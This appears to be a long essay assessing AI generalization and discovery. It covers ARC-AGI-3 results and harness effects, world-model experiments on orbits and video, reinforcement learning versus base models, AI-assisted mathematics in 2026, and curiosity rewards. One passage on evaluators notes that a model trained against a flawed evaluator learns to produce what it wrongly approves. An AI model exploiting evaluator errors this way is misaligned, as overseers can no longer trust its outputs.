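In the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve every game, while the strongest AI models scored below 1%. Scoring follows Chollet's definition in counting how much experience a player needs. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished it, among about 500 members of the public. An agent that takes twice as many actions gets about a quarter of the credit, and later levels count for more. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, presumably because many took more actions than the baseline or did not finish.

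| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Strongest models | – | under 1% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The September and November figures come from ARC Prize, and Mowshowitz quotes the November ones in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%. High scores are not confined to the largest companies. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the year's open competition scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, up from 24.03% a year earlier, and that another team won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. The winning programs are open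 source and run offline.

The critics can no longer cite ARC as something scaled-up models cannot do. But the results support the combined claim much more than the imitation claim, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model's abilities to reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, and Faisal attributes the competition's progress to symbolic reasoning and to adapting models while they work on a puzzle.

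On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had wrongly expected that models would still need more exploration than people even after learning to finish the games. GPT-6 Astra was much more expensive than the human testers, however. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, whereas ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted.

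The score counts actions but ignores prior knowledge, which Chollet's formula also divides by. Astra began each game with what it had learned from an enormous amount of text and practice, and a developer who has seen 25 public games can build thousands like them to train a model on. People also start with years of experience, sometimes including video games. Nobody can measure both kinds of prior experience on one scale, so the results show that Astra learns new games in very few actions, but not that it is more intelligent than a person by Chollet's full definition.

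### What the adapted setup supplied

GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ by 30 points because the two test setups retain different information between moves. The standard setup, used for every company's models, retains only the notes the model saves. The adapted setup uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses a long history into a summary.

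OpenAI had already argued for those features in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games. The official software deleted the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score rose to 38.3% and the model wrote a sixth as much.

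The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* takes the sceptical view, while OpenAI cites the 99.9% and describes the benchmark as saturated. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score because it thinks they measure different things. One compares models under identical conditions, and the other measures how well a model does with the memory its maker designed for it. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with the standard setup.

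The surrounding software matters, as the sceptics say, but the adapted setup contains no information about the games. A person who forgot their reasoning after each move would probably play badly too. ARC Prize's results for different amounts of reasoning also suggest that memory was the main obstacle. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning setting at "none", and at least 98% at every other setting. On the standard setup, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across the same settings. The model could evidently discover the rules, but it was much worse at deciding what to write down for later. This is a weakness in a system meant to work without help, since animals manage their own memory.

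ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI. The games are small, their rules never change at random, and each has a fixed goal that somebody designed. Even a perfect score is therefore little evidence of how well a system would handle problems where the goal is unclear or there are too many rules to discover.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

A player has to find some of a game's rules to win, but a model may predict data well without finding the rule that produced it, even when that rule is simple. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler predicted the planets' positions by treating their paths as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity, which also accounts for tides and falling stones. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law of gravity.

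A network with 109 million parameters, built like a language model, learned to predict the next positions of suns and planets from 10 million simulated solar systems, encoded as 20 billion tokens. It predicted positions almost perfectly in systems it had not seen, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

The team then trained the network a little further, on the new task of predicting the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law gives this force as F = G m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that already used something like this law to predict orbits should need few examples. Yet after seeing 1% of the forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

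In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, the team used a program to search for the formula that best fit the network's predictions. The program produced a different formula for each of five samples of predictions, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance.

The data were sufficient to find the law. A very simple method, which copied from the two most similar known cases, recovered Newton's formula in all five samples. But Vafa and colleagues had given that method the true masses, positions and velocities, whereas the network had to infer the masses from the motion, so the task may have been harder for the network.

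The team's experiments with the board game Othello suggest how a network can predict well with little understanding. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always predicted a legal next move. When the team trained one to reconstruct the board, its boards were often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. Training on the next token rewards a network for telling two boards apart only if the difference affects what comes next. The pretraining was still useful. After the same extra training, a pretrained network could tell which colour had more pieces 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one without pretraining.

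Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute much of the orbit failure to how Vafa's team presented the data. The team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so the network started training with no indication that neighbouring positions were closer together than distant ones. Liu and colleagues used continuous numbers instead and added noise during training to make the network more robust. It then predicted well but still represented ellipses better than forces.

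It switched to forces when they let it see only the last two positions. The reason lies in a standard approximation for motion over a short interval Δt:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

When the network is given two positions, the only unknown on the right-hand side is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass, so the network has to compute it. Liu and colleagues could read the force from its internal activity with an R² of about 0.999, compared with 0.9 for a network given 100 positions. The 100-position network could fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue the curve, which made its long-range predictions better.

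This is good evidence that such networks can represent Newton's law. It gives less support to the hope that better prediction alone will lead a network to the law, because the better predictor here relied on ellipses. Liu and colleagues also chose the two-position limit because they already knew Newton's equations, and they used a single fixed sun, so the network did not have to infer the sun's mass.

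Another attempt to repair the orbit model had mixed results. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) used a network almost the same size as Vafa's. When they also trained it to predict angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, its average squared error in position fell from 1.08 to 0.14, although results without the extra target varied a lot between training runs. Predicting forces remained difficult. The best of their nine versions averaged 0.54, up from 0.34 for the plain network, on a scale where 1 means that every predicted force points the right way.

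All these networks are tiny by current standards and were trained only on orbits. Vafa and colleagues also gave three general models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the positions in five solar systems with ten known force values for each. Most of the models' predictions were poor, but the trial was small, the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, and all three models are now old.

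*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gave general models a fairer test, using 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws, such as gravity that fades unusually fast or invisible matter that pulls on everything else. An agent chooses where to place particles, watches them move, then submits an explanation and a program that predicts new cases. It passes only if both are good. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of eleven models, passed 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and half within five attempts. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions but passed fewer worlds, apparently because it settled on a formula early and adjusted the numbers instead of rethinking the formula.

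The agents failed mostly in worlds with hidden components, often because they had not run enough experiments. Another language model graded the explanations, which adds some uncertainty. The agents were also older than GPT-6 and used default settings. Even so, they found many laws that they could not simply have remembered, so the orbit experiment is not representative of what large models can do when they can use tools and run experiments.

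### Video models and falling balls

Video raises the same question, since LeCun and others hope that models will learn physics by watching it. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video generators on simple two-dimensional simulations of balls that moved at constant speed, collided or followed the curve of a thrown object. The models had to generate the rest of each video from its first few frames. The team varied the training set from 30,000 to 3 million videos and tried several model sizes.

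Within the range of speeds and sizes in the training videos, more data and larger models brought the error close to the limit of what the team could measure. For constant motion, the error in speed fell to 0.012. For balls that were faster, slower, larger or smaller than any in training, it was 0.427, and scaling made little difference, even though constant motion is one of the simplest physical laws.

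The models seemed to copy the nearest training example. A model trained on red balls and blue squares, for instance, would turn a blue ball into a blue square. Colour had the most influence on which example a model copied, then size, speed and shape.

Scaling worked better when the test used familiar objects in new combinations. As the number of combinations in training rose from 6 to 60, the share of generated videos of unseen combinations that broke physical laws fell from 67% to 10%. This matters for the optimists' case because many problems that look new are combinations of familiar parts. A large model trained on varied video may rarely encounter anything as unfamiliar as a speed outside its training range. The experiment can't show how often that would happen, because its models had fewer than a billion parameters and were trained only on simple shapes.

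Christou and colleagues tested what a video model gains from having some mechanics built in. The first version predicted images of a swinging pendulum and decoded its position from them. The second decoded the starting position once and then moved the pendulum forward using equations that it had partly learned. Over 400 steps, the average error in angle was 0.88 radians for the first version and 0.22 for the second. For a pendulum slowed by friction, the second version's error in acceleration was 0.41 under the original conditions and 2.74 with a longer rod, compared with about 10 for the first version in both cases. The built-in structure helped a good deal outside the training conditions, but the error still grew. Both versions learned from labels giving the true positions and speeds, which ordinary video does not contain.

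### A claimed proof that learning cannot succeed

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue that learning human-like behaviour from data is computationally intractable, meaning the time required grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish. This is a much stronger claim than any of the experiments above could support.

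They imagine an engineer who has perfect data and can use any learning method. The data consist of situations paired with things a person might do in them. The engineer has to find a program A, no longer than a set limit, that satisfies:

P(A(s) is in B_s) ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε

Here s is a situation drawn from the data, B_s is the set of human-like behaviours in that situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and ε is a small margin. If 3 out of 100 possible replies would be human-like, random guessing succeeds 3% of the time. The claimed result looks very strong because the program has to do only slightly better than that.

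The proof shows that a fast method for this task would also solve a problem that computer scientists have good reason to think has no fast solution. The problem is to decide whether a short program could have produced all of a given set of yes-or-no data or whether no short program can do noticeably better than chance. The engineer's method would settle this by finding a useful program in the first case and none in the second. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists and that AI systems built in the near future will be "at best decoys".

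Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argues in his reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows that no method can learn quickly from every possible set of situations and behaviours that a short program could produce, but human behaviour covers only some of those sets.

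Encryption illustrates how learning from any data differs from learning to behave like people. Suppose that each situation is an encrypted message and the right behaviour is to state the first letter of the original. A short program containing the key would always succeed, but if the encryption were good, nobody could find that program from examples. A method that could learn from any data would have to break the encryption, while a method that learns to behave like people would face a problem this hard only if the patterns in human behaviour were equally hard to find.

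Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. It would need a precise definition of "human-like" to show that this particular behaviour is hard to learn. It would also have to account for a learning system's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some patterns over others when the data fit both. A system with suitable biases can learn quickly from one kind of data even though it would fail on most others. More simply, if the argument worked without any facts about human behaviour, it would also rule out learning to recognise handwritten digits, which computers have done well for decades.

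The proof therefore depends on the premise that human behaviour is as hard to learn from as the worst data a short program could produce. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that behaviour is far more varied than handwriting, and that success on small problems does not show how the difficulty grows. Both points are good reasons to suspect that the premise is true, but they do not establish it, as the proof requires.

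Guerzhoy does not prove that human behaviour is easy to learn either, but the performance of language models is some evidence that at least part of it is. With a loss of 1.8 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a model typically gives the next token in human writing a probability of about 17%, compared with 0.001% for a random guess. But writing is only one part of human behaviour, and familiar writing is easier to predict than what a person would do in a situation nobody has written about.

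## Discovery of new solutions

The simulated worlds in *DiscoverPhysics* had laws that their designers already knew. Discovery in the full sense means finding a solution that nobody knew, and Sutton argues that generative models can't do this by themselves because they can't tell which of their new ideas are good.

### Sutton's argument

The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* summarises Sutton's June 2026 talk, "AI Creativity and Discovery". Sutton argued that a generative model learns to produce outputs that resemble its examples, so when an output is good, its quality usually comes from the examples. A truly new output goes beyond them, and the model has no way to test whether it is good. Sutton compared this to an old joke about research whose good parts aren't new and whose new parts aren't good. When a model gives this kind of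 new output in answer to a factual question, people call it a hallucination.

In his account, discovery takes three steps. Variation produces many different options, evaluation tests them, and selective retention keeps the ones that work so that later attempts can build on them. In evolution, for example, mutation supplies the variation, survival is the test, and inheritance preserves what works. Ordinary generative AI has plenty of variation but no evaluation. It may produce a valuable new idea, but "if its value is unrecognized, it flickers away and is lost".

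The first part of this argument seems too strong, because an output can be new without being random. A model that has learned to add can correctly add two long numbers that never occurred together in its training text. The second part is more convincing, because if one in fifty of a model's new ideas is good, something still has to identify the good one.

Sutton also thinks some existing systems are capable of "true creativity and true discovery". His examples include AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the world's best players; AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs for a computer to check; and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code is a language model in a harness that runs the programs it writes and shows it whether they work. Most people would call that generative AI, but Sutton uses the term only for models that don't evaluate their own output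 while they run. His argument therefore counts against the imitation claim and fits the combined claim quite well. The Decoder adds that nobody knows how far systems of this kind can go beyond programming, games and other tasks with clear tests.

### Two ways to keep what works

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers goes through all three of Sutton's steps. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a competition problem, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. Two match and score 1, and six score 0. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method, the training program subtracts the average score, 0.25, from each score and divides by the standard deviation, 0.43. Each right solution gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The program then changes the model's parameters to make every token of the right solutions more likely and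 every token of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to those weights. The model now stores what worked, which may help with other problems. But the program checks only the final answer, so a lucky solution with bad reasoning gets the same score as a sound one.

*AlphaEvolve* (2025), by Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a system that searches for computer programs and stores the successful ones outside the model. One of its tasks was the kissing problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. The answer is 12 in three dimensions but unknown in eleven, where the best known arrangement before AlphaEvolve had 592 spheres.

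A person first writes a simple program that arranges spheres, and an evaluator that rejects overlaps and counts the rest. In each round, the harness takes an earlier program from an archive and shows it to a language model along with other programs and their scores. The model proposes an edit, such as starting from a more symmetrical pattern. The evaluator runs and scores the edited program, and the harness decides whether to add it to the archive. The archive keeps some lower-scoring programs that work differently, because a search that kept only the best could easily get stuck. After many rounds, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres.

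The language model's parameters never change during this search, so solving one problem doesn't make it better at the next. Its suggestions are still much more useful than random changes, which almost always break a program. Because the model was trained on a great deal of code, it can propose changes that run and have some chance of helping.

### Does training create abilities or sharpen them?

If reinforcement learning only makes a model quicker to produce solutions it could already produce, pretraining sets the limit on what the model can discover. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

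Suppose a test has two problems. Before reinforcement learning, the model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. Afterwards, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 16% | 45% |
| pass@200 | 99% | 50% |

The trained model does much better with one attempt, but it can no longer solve the second problem. With 200 attempts, the untrained model will almost certainly solve both.

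In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. Given enough attempts, the original models could also solve nearly every problem that the trained models could. By contrast, training on solutions written by a stronger model widened the range of problems a model could solve.

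Yue's team read some of the original models' solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning among them, which suggests that the models didn't succeed only by guessing numerical answers over many attempts. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a lucky guess is unlikely to pass a set of tests.

*ProRL* (2025), from researchers at Nvidia, argues that the usual training runs were too short and too narrow. The researchers trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. The original model failed some of the puzzles no matter how many attempts it had, while the trained model solved them almost every time. The range of problems the model could solve grew most where the original was weakest. On some mathematics tests, where the original was already strong, the range hardly grew or even shrank, as Yue and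 colleagues would have predicted.

The two results may be compatible if reinforcement learning creates new abilities mainly by combining old ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it to apply two in a row. The model could then apply longer sequences than any it had practised. Ordinary training on worked examples of the same two-step problems did not have this effect.

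Measuring ability with very large values of k is also odd, because a language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so any model would eventually write any proof with unlimited attempts. Suppose a proof has 1,000 tokens, and an untrained model gives each correct token a probability of 50%. It would write the proof about once in 10^301 attempts. If training raises the probability to 99%, the model needs about 23,000 attempts. Only the trained model would find the proof in practice, even though the change could be called sharpening because the original probability wasn't zero. Discovery should therefore be judged by what a model can find in a feasible number of attempts.

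### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics has an unusually good evaluator in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. If the formal statement matches the intended theorem and Lean accepts the proof, the theorem is true. This may be why AI's most striking discoveries of 2026 were in mathematics, although the first two were counterexamples that people could check without Lean.

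In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A 10 × 10 grid with unit spacing has 180 such pairs. Shrinking the grid so that points √5 apart become one unit apart raises the count to 288. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than a well-scaled grid: for any positive number c, however small, the count would stay below n^(1+c) once n was large enough. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that OpenAI published a counterexample in May 2026. People were reusing its technique a week later. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* cites the result as a significant autonomous contribution by AI.

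By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had refuted the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns maps that move points according to polynomial formulas. It says that if such a map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches space near each point, is a nonzero constant, then another polynomial map undoes it. For example, the map (x, y) → (x + y², y) has a determinant of 1 everywhere, and (u, v) → (u − v², v) undoes it.

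Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, observed in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the example is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. Verifying it only requires multiplying out the determinant and confirming that two different points land in the same place, so the map has no inverse. Three polynomials of degree 7 in three variables have 360 coefficients, and even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10^172 candidates to search. Random variation with a perfect evaluator would fit Sutton's description of discovery but would never finish. Some of the credit must therefore go to whatever proposed good candidates, though how much of that was the model's work and how much was its users' can't be determined from the finished example.

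On 6 October, OpenAI released an internal model's results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by the company's count, 63% of the problems were fully solved and another 27% were solved in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model did more than search for exceptions.

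One of these results was a faster way to multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. The method taught in schools takes about n³ operations for two n-by-n matrices, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. Decades of research had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2 eventually. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, lists a proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, so doubling n multiplies the work by less than five. Andreas Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports the second half of the result, which OpenAI released in November. This half proves that no method can have a lower exponent. A program search like AlphaEvolve could in principle have found a faster method, but it could not have proved that no better one exists.

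The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It states that all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a particular line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If this is true, the number of primes below x differs from a standard estimate by at most roughly √x. The October release had included a weaker result, with a bound of about x^(7/8). For x = 10^24, the two bounds are about 10^12 and 10^21.

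Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, in 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two tools had confirmed that its theorem exactly matches the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Lean's standard mathematical library. Several independent checkers had then accepted the proof.

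### How much people contributed

People chose all of these problems, but what they did afterwards varied a lot. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says a single agent produced almost all of the 372 results, each from a single prompt. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't check how many hints the other prompts contained. The company also says the weaker result on the zeta function did not come from its standard procedure. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the average computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

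The Riemann proof was much more of a collaboration. According to Alpöge's account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he and Claude had been working on a simplified "toy" problem that combined two very different ideas, one of them new. He guided them to a similar setting in the real problem, and from there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me".

The proof builds on a known argument for a simpler, related hypothesis. That argument uses multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude replaced multiplicity with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that carry a function from one symmetrical setting to another. Claude suggested using √X lifts for a sum of length X, which Alpöge expected to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

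Epoch AI counts a problem as solved by AI only if the core ideas unambiguously came from AI. It refused to credit AI with another result because one of its human authors thought it practically impossible to separate their reasoning from the AI's. By that standard, the Riemann proof probably counts as a joint discovery. It is good evidence of what Claude can do with expert guidance, but weaker evidence that Claude could have found the proof alone.

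### How often the models succeed

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than between 1992 and 2025 combined. Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) quotes another figure from the analysis, which is that 95 of the top 300 were resolved in 2026, 88 of them by AI or by people working with it. How often papers mention a problem is a rough guide to its importance, but the ranking at least prevents a flood of obscure results from inflating the count.

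Those figures leave out the failures. In April, Tao said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that models were having "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures" and were good at finding low-hanging fruit. The remark about low-hanging fruit is hard to maintain after the Riemann hypothesis. His description of scattered successes and unreported failures still holds, although some developers and researchers now report how many problems a model attempted.

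Glitchwire reports results for AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that combines language models with Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom set a harder test in *FrontierMath Erdős*. They selected 68 of 652 open Erdős problems for interest and difficulty, and gave each model a budget of $300 per problem to find a Lean proof without help.

| System | Problems attempted | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus, Erdős problems | 353 | 2.5% |
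| AlphaProof Nexus, conjectures about number sequences | 492 | 8.9% |
| OpenAI's internal model, October release | about 4,000 | about 6% fully |
| GPT-6 Astra, *FrontierMath Erdős* | 68 | 3% |

The rows aren't a ranking, because the problems and budgets differ. A 3% success rate means that even a strong model usually fails on a hard open problem within a modest budget. It doesn't mean that the models are weak, since nobody who had tried the 68 problems had solved any of them.

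### New proofs and new theories

Tom Zahavy, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on AlphaProof, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that language models lack a different part of discovery, the leap from experience to basic principles. He grants that they are good at finding patterns in data and at deduction. The idea of the leap comes from a letter that Albert Einstein wrote in 1952 about how science works. In Einstein's picture, a scientist leaps from experience to a set of basic principles, with no logical path between them, then deduces consequences from the principles and compares those with experience.

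His example is general relativity. In 1907, Einstein imagined a person falling freely and realised that the person wouldn't feel their own weight. This suggested that gravity and acceleration might be two views of the same thing, and he spent the next eight years working out the consequences. Newton's theory predicted nearly everything astronomers could measure at the time, so a system trained to reduce its prediction error would have gained little by replacing it. The orbit experiment by Vafa and colleagues showed something similar on a small scale, where a network predicted almost perfectly without using Newton's law. Zahavy suggests that a machine would need a physical world model in which it could imagine such situations.

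The mathematical results don't refute him, because Lean's rules were fixed in advance and somebody had already stated each conjecture. But they do show that a model can solve open problems by connecting things people already knew. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised a favourite technique of his in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and called the solutions "deeply creative". Another of the October proofs shows that no algorithm can decide in every case whether an equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had been stuck because they couldn't find a simple enough way to define the whole numbers within the fractions, and the model's proof doesn't need one.

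It is also unclear how different Einstein's leap was from making connections. He needed a geometry of curved space and found one that Bernhard Riemann had developed half a century earlier. But the idea of describing gravity with such a geometry was his, and no proof checker could have confirmed that it was right. Zahavy's argument is strongest here, because a new theory changes the questions a checker would need to be given.

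Most of science and nearly all of ordinary life lack an evaluator as quick and reliable as Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. One reason to take this seriously is that testing ideas can be expensive or slow. If one idea in a thousand is good and each test costs a cent, finding it costs about $10. If each test is a $1,000 laboratory experiment, finding it costs about $1 million. If each test takes a year, researchers have to rely mainly on starting with better ideas.

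An evaluator's errors matter even more than the cost of running it. Suppose again that one idea in a thousand is good, but the evaluator is an expert or another model that misjudges 1% of ideas. Out of a thousand ideas, it will approve about ten bad ones along with the good one. Reinforcement learning against such an evaluator can make this worse, because the model being trained learns to produce whatever the evaluator wrongly approves.

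A simulation is cheaper than an experiment, and for many engineering problems it is accurate enough. However, it can only test ideas against the theory its programmers built into it. Mercury's orbit turns 43 seconds of arc (about a hundredth of a degree) per century faster than Newton's theory predicts. A simulator built on Newton's laws would have marked Einstein's correct prediction as an error, and only astronomers' records of the real planet could have shown which was right.

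## Curiosity and self-chosen goals

Even an accurate evaluator can hold a search back, because it scores each attempt by how good it is now, not by what it might lead to. An evaluator also needs a problem to score attempts against, and people chose all the mathematics problems that AI systems solved in 2026. Children and animals find many of their own problems. Researchers who want machines to do the same usually start from intrinsic motivation, a reward for learning or novelty itself.

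### When rewarding progress prevents it

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, showed how a sensible reward can stop a system from reaching the goal the reward was designed for. They evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. In each round, a program copied the highest-scoring networks and made random changes to the copies.

The ordinary fitness score was higher the closer the robot finished to the goal. But the maze had dead ends that were close to the goal and separated from it by a wall. Suppose one robot finishes in a dead end 10 units from the goal, and another starts along the true route but runs out of time 60 units away. The first robot scores higher, so its descendants fill the dead end. Robots that start to leave it score worse, so selection removes them.

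The alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards a robot for finishing where few others have:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the robot's finishing point, and μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest finishing points, drawn from other robots and an archive of earlier ones. The first robot to enter a dead end gets a high score, but the hundredth gets almost nothing because it has so many neighbours. Robots can keep scoring only by reaching new parts of the maze, one of which contains the goal.

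| Successful runs | Novelty search | Fitness | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier maze | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Harder maze | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Harder maze without two outer walls | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

In the harder maze, rewarding robots for getting close to the goal worked no better than choosing them at random. But novelty search also nearly always failed once the robots could leave the maze, because they could score as novel by wandering further into the empty space outside.

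Novelty search also depends on what counts as different, and Lehman and Stanley had to use their understanding of the problem to decide this. They compared the robots' finishing positions, which are very relevant in a maze. When they compared only the robots' distances from the goal, the search solved the harder maze in 11 of 40 runs.

Visitors to Picbreeder, a website from Stanley's research group, made that decision by eye. They bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. One picture of a car descended from an alien face whose eyes had turned into wheels, an ancestor that nobody trying to breed a car would have chosen.

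### Formulas for curiosity

Novelty search compares many robots over many generations. A single agent needs a reward at every step, which engineers usually add to the reward for its task:

total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

The number β sets how much curiosity counts. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed two versions of the intrinsic reward in 1991, which Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, compare. The first is prediction error:

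r = ‖predicted observation − actual observation‖

The agent gets a larger reward when its world model makes larger prediction errors, so it goes where it has something to learn. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) reports that agents trained only on this kind of reward learned to play many Atari games without receiving the game's score. One likely reason is that losing often sends the agent back to an opening scene it can already predict, where it gets little reward.

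Schmidhuber's second version, learning progress, rewards improvement:

r = error before learning from the observation − error afterwards

Empowerment is a different idea, which rewards an agent for having control over what it will sense next. *Empowerment* (2013) treats the world as a channel through which the agent's actions send information to its own sensors, and defines empowerment as the capacity of that channel:

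empowerment = max I(A; S′)

Empowerment is the maximum of I(A; S′), the number of bits that the action A reveals about the next sensor reading S′, over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains that an agent that can reliably bring about N distinguishable outcomes has log₂ N bits of empowerment, so a person who can leave a room by any of four doors has 2 bits. An agent rewarded for empowerment might therefore pick up a key before it had any use for one. But it might also stay among the four doors forever, because its reward depends on having options and not on using them. Calculating empowerment also takes a lot of computation, so *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) and similar work rely on approximations.

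### The noisy television

Prediction error has a well-known flaw, which researchers illustrate with a television that shows static. Suppose an agent can look at either of two screens, each with 200 pixels that are black (0) or white (1). One screen always shows the same picture, and the other shows new static each time. An agent that knows nothing does best to guess 0.5 for every pixel, so its error on either screen is √(200 × 0.5²), or about 7.07. If each look at the picture halves the error, the average rewards are:

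| Look | Prediction error, picture | Prediction error, static | Learning progress, picture | Learning progress, static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 3.54 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.54 | 7.07 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.77 | 7.07 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 7.07 | 0.44 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error will soon watch only television static, because static stays unpredictable. Rewarding learning progress avoids this, since the agent will study a picture it can learn to predict until it has little left to learn, and then look for something else. Rewarding empowerment, the agent's control over its surroundings, also works if the agent cannot influence the static, because watching it then adds no control.

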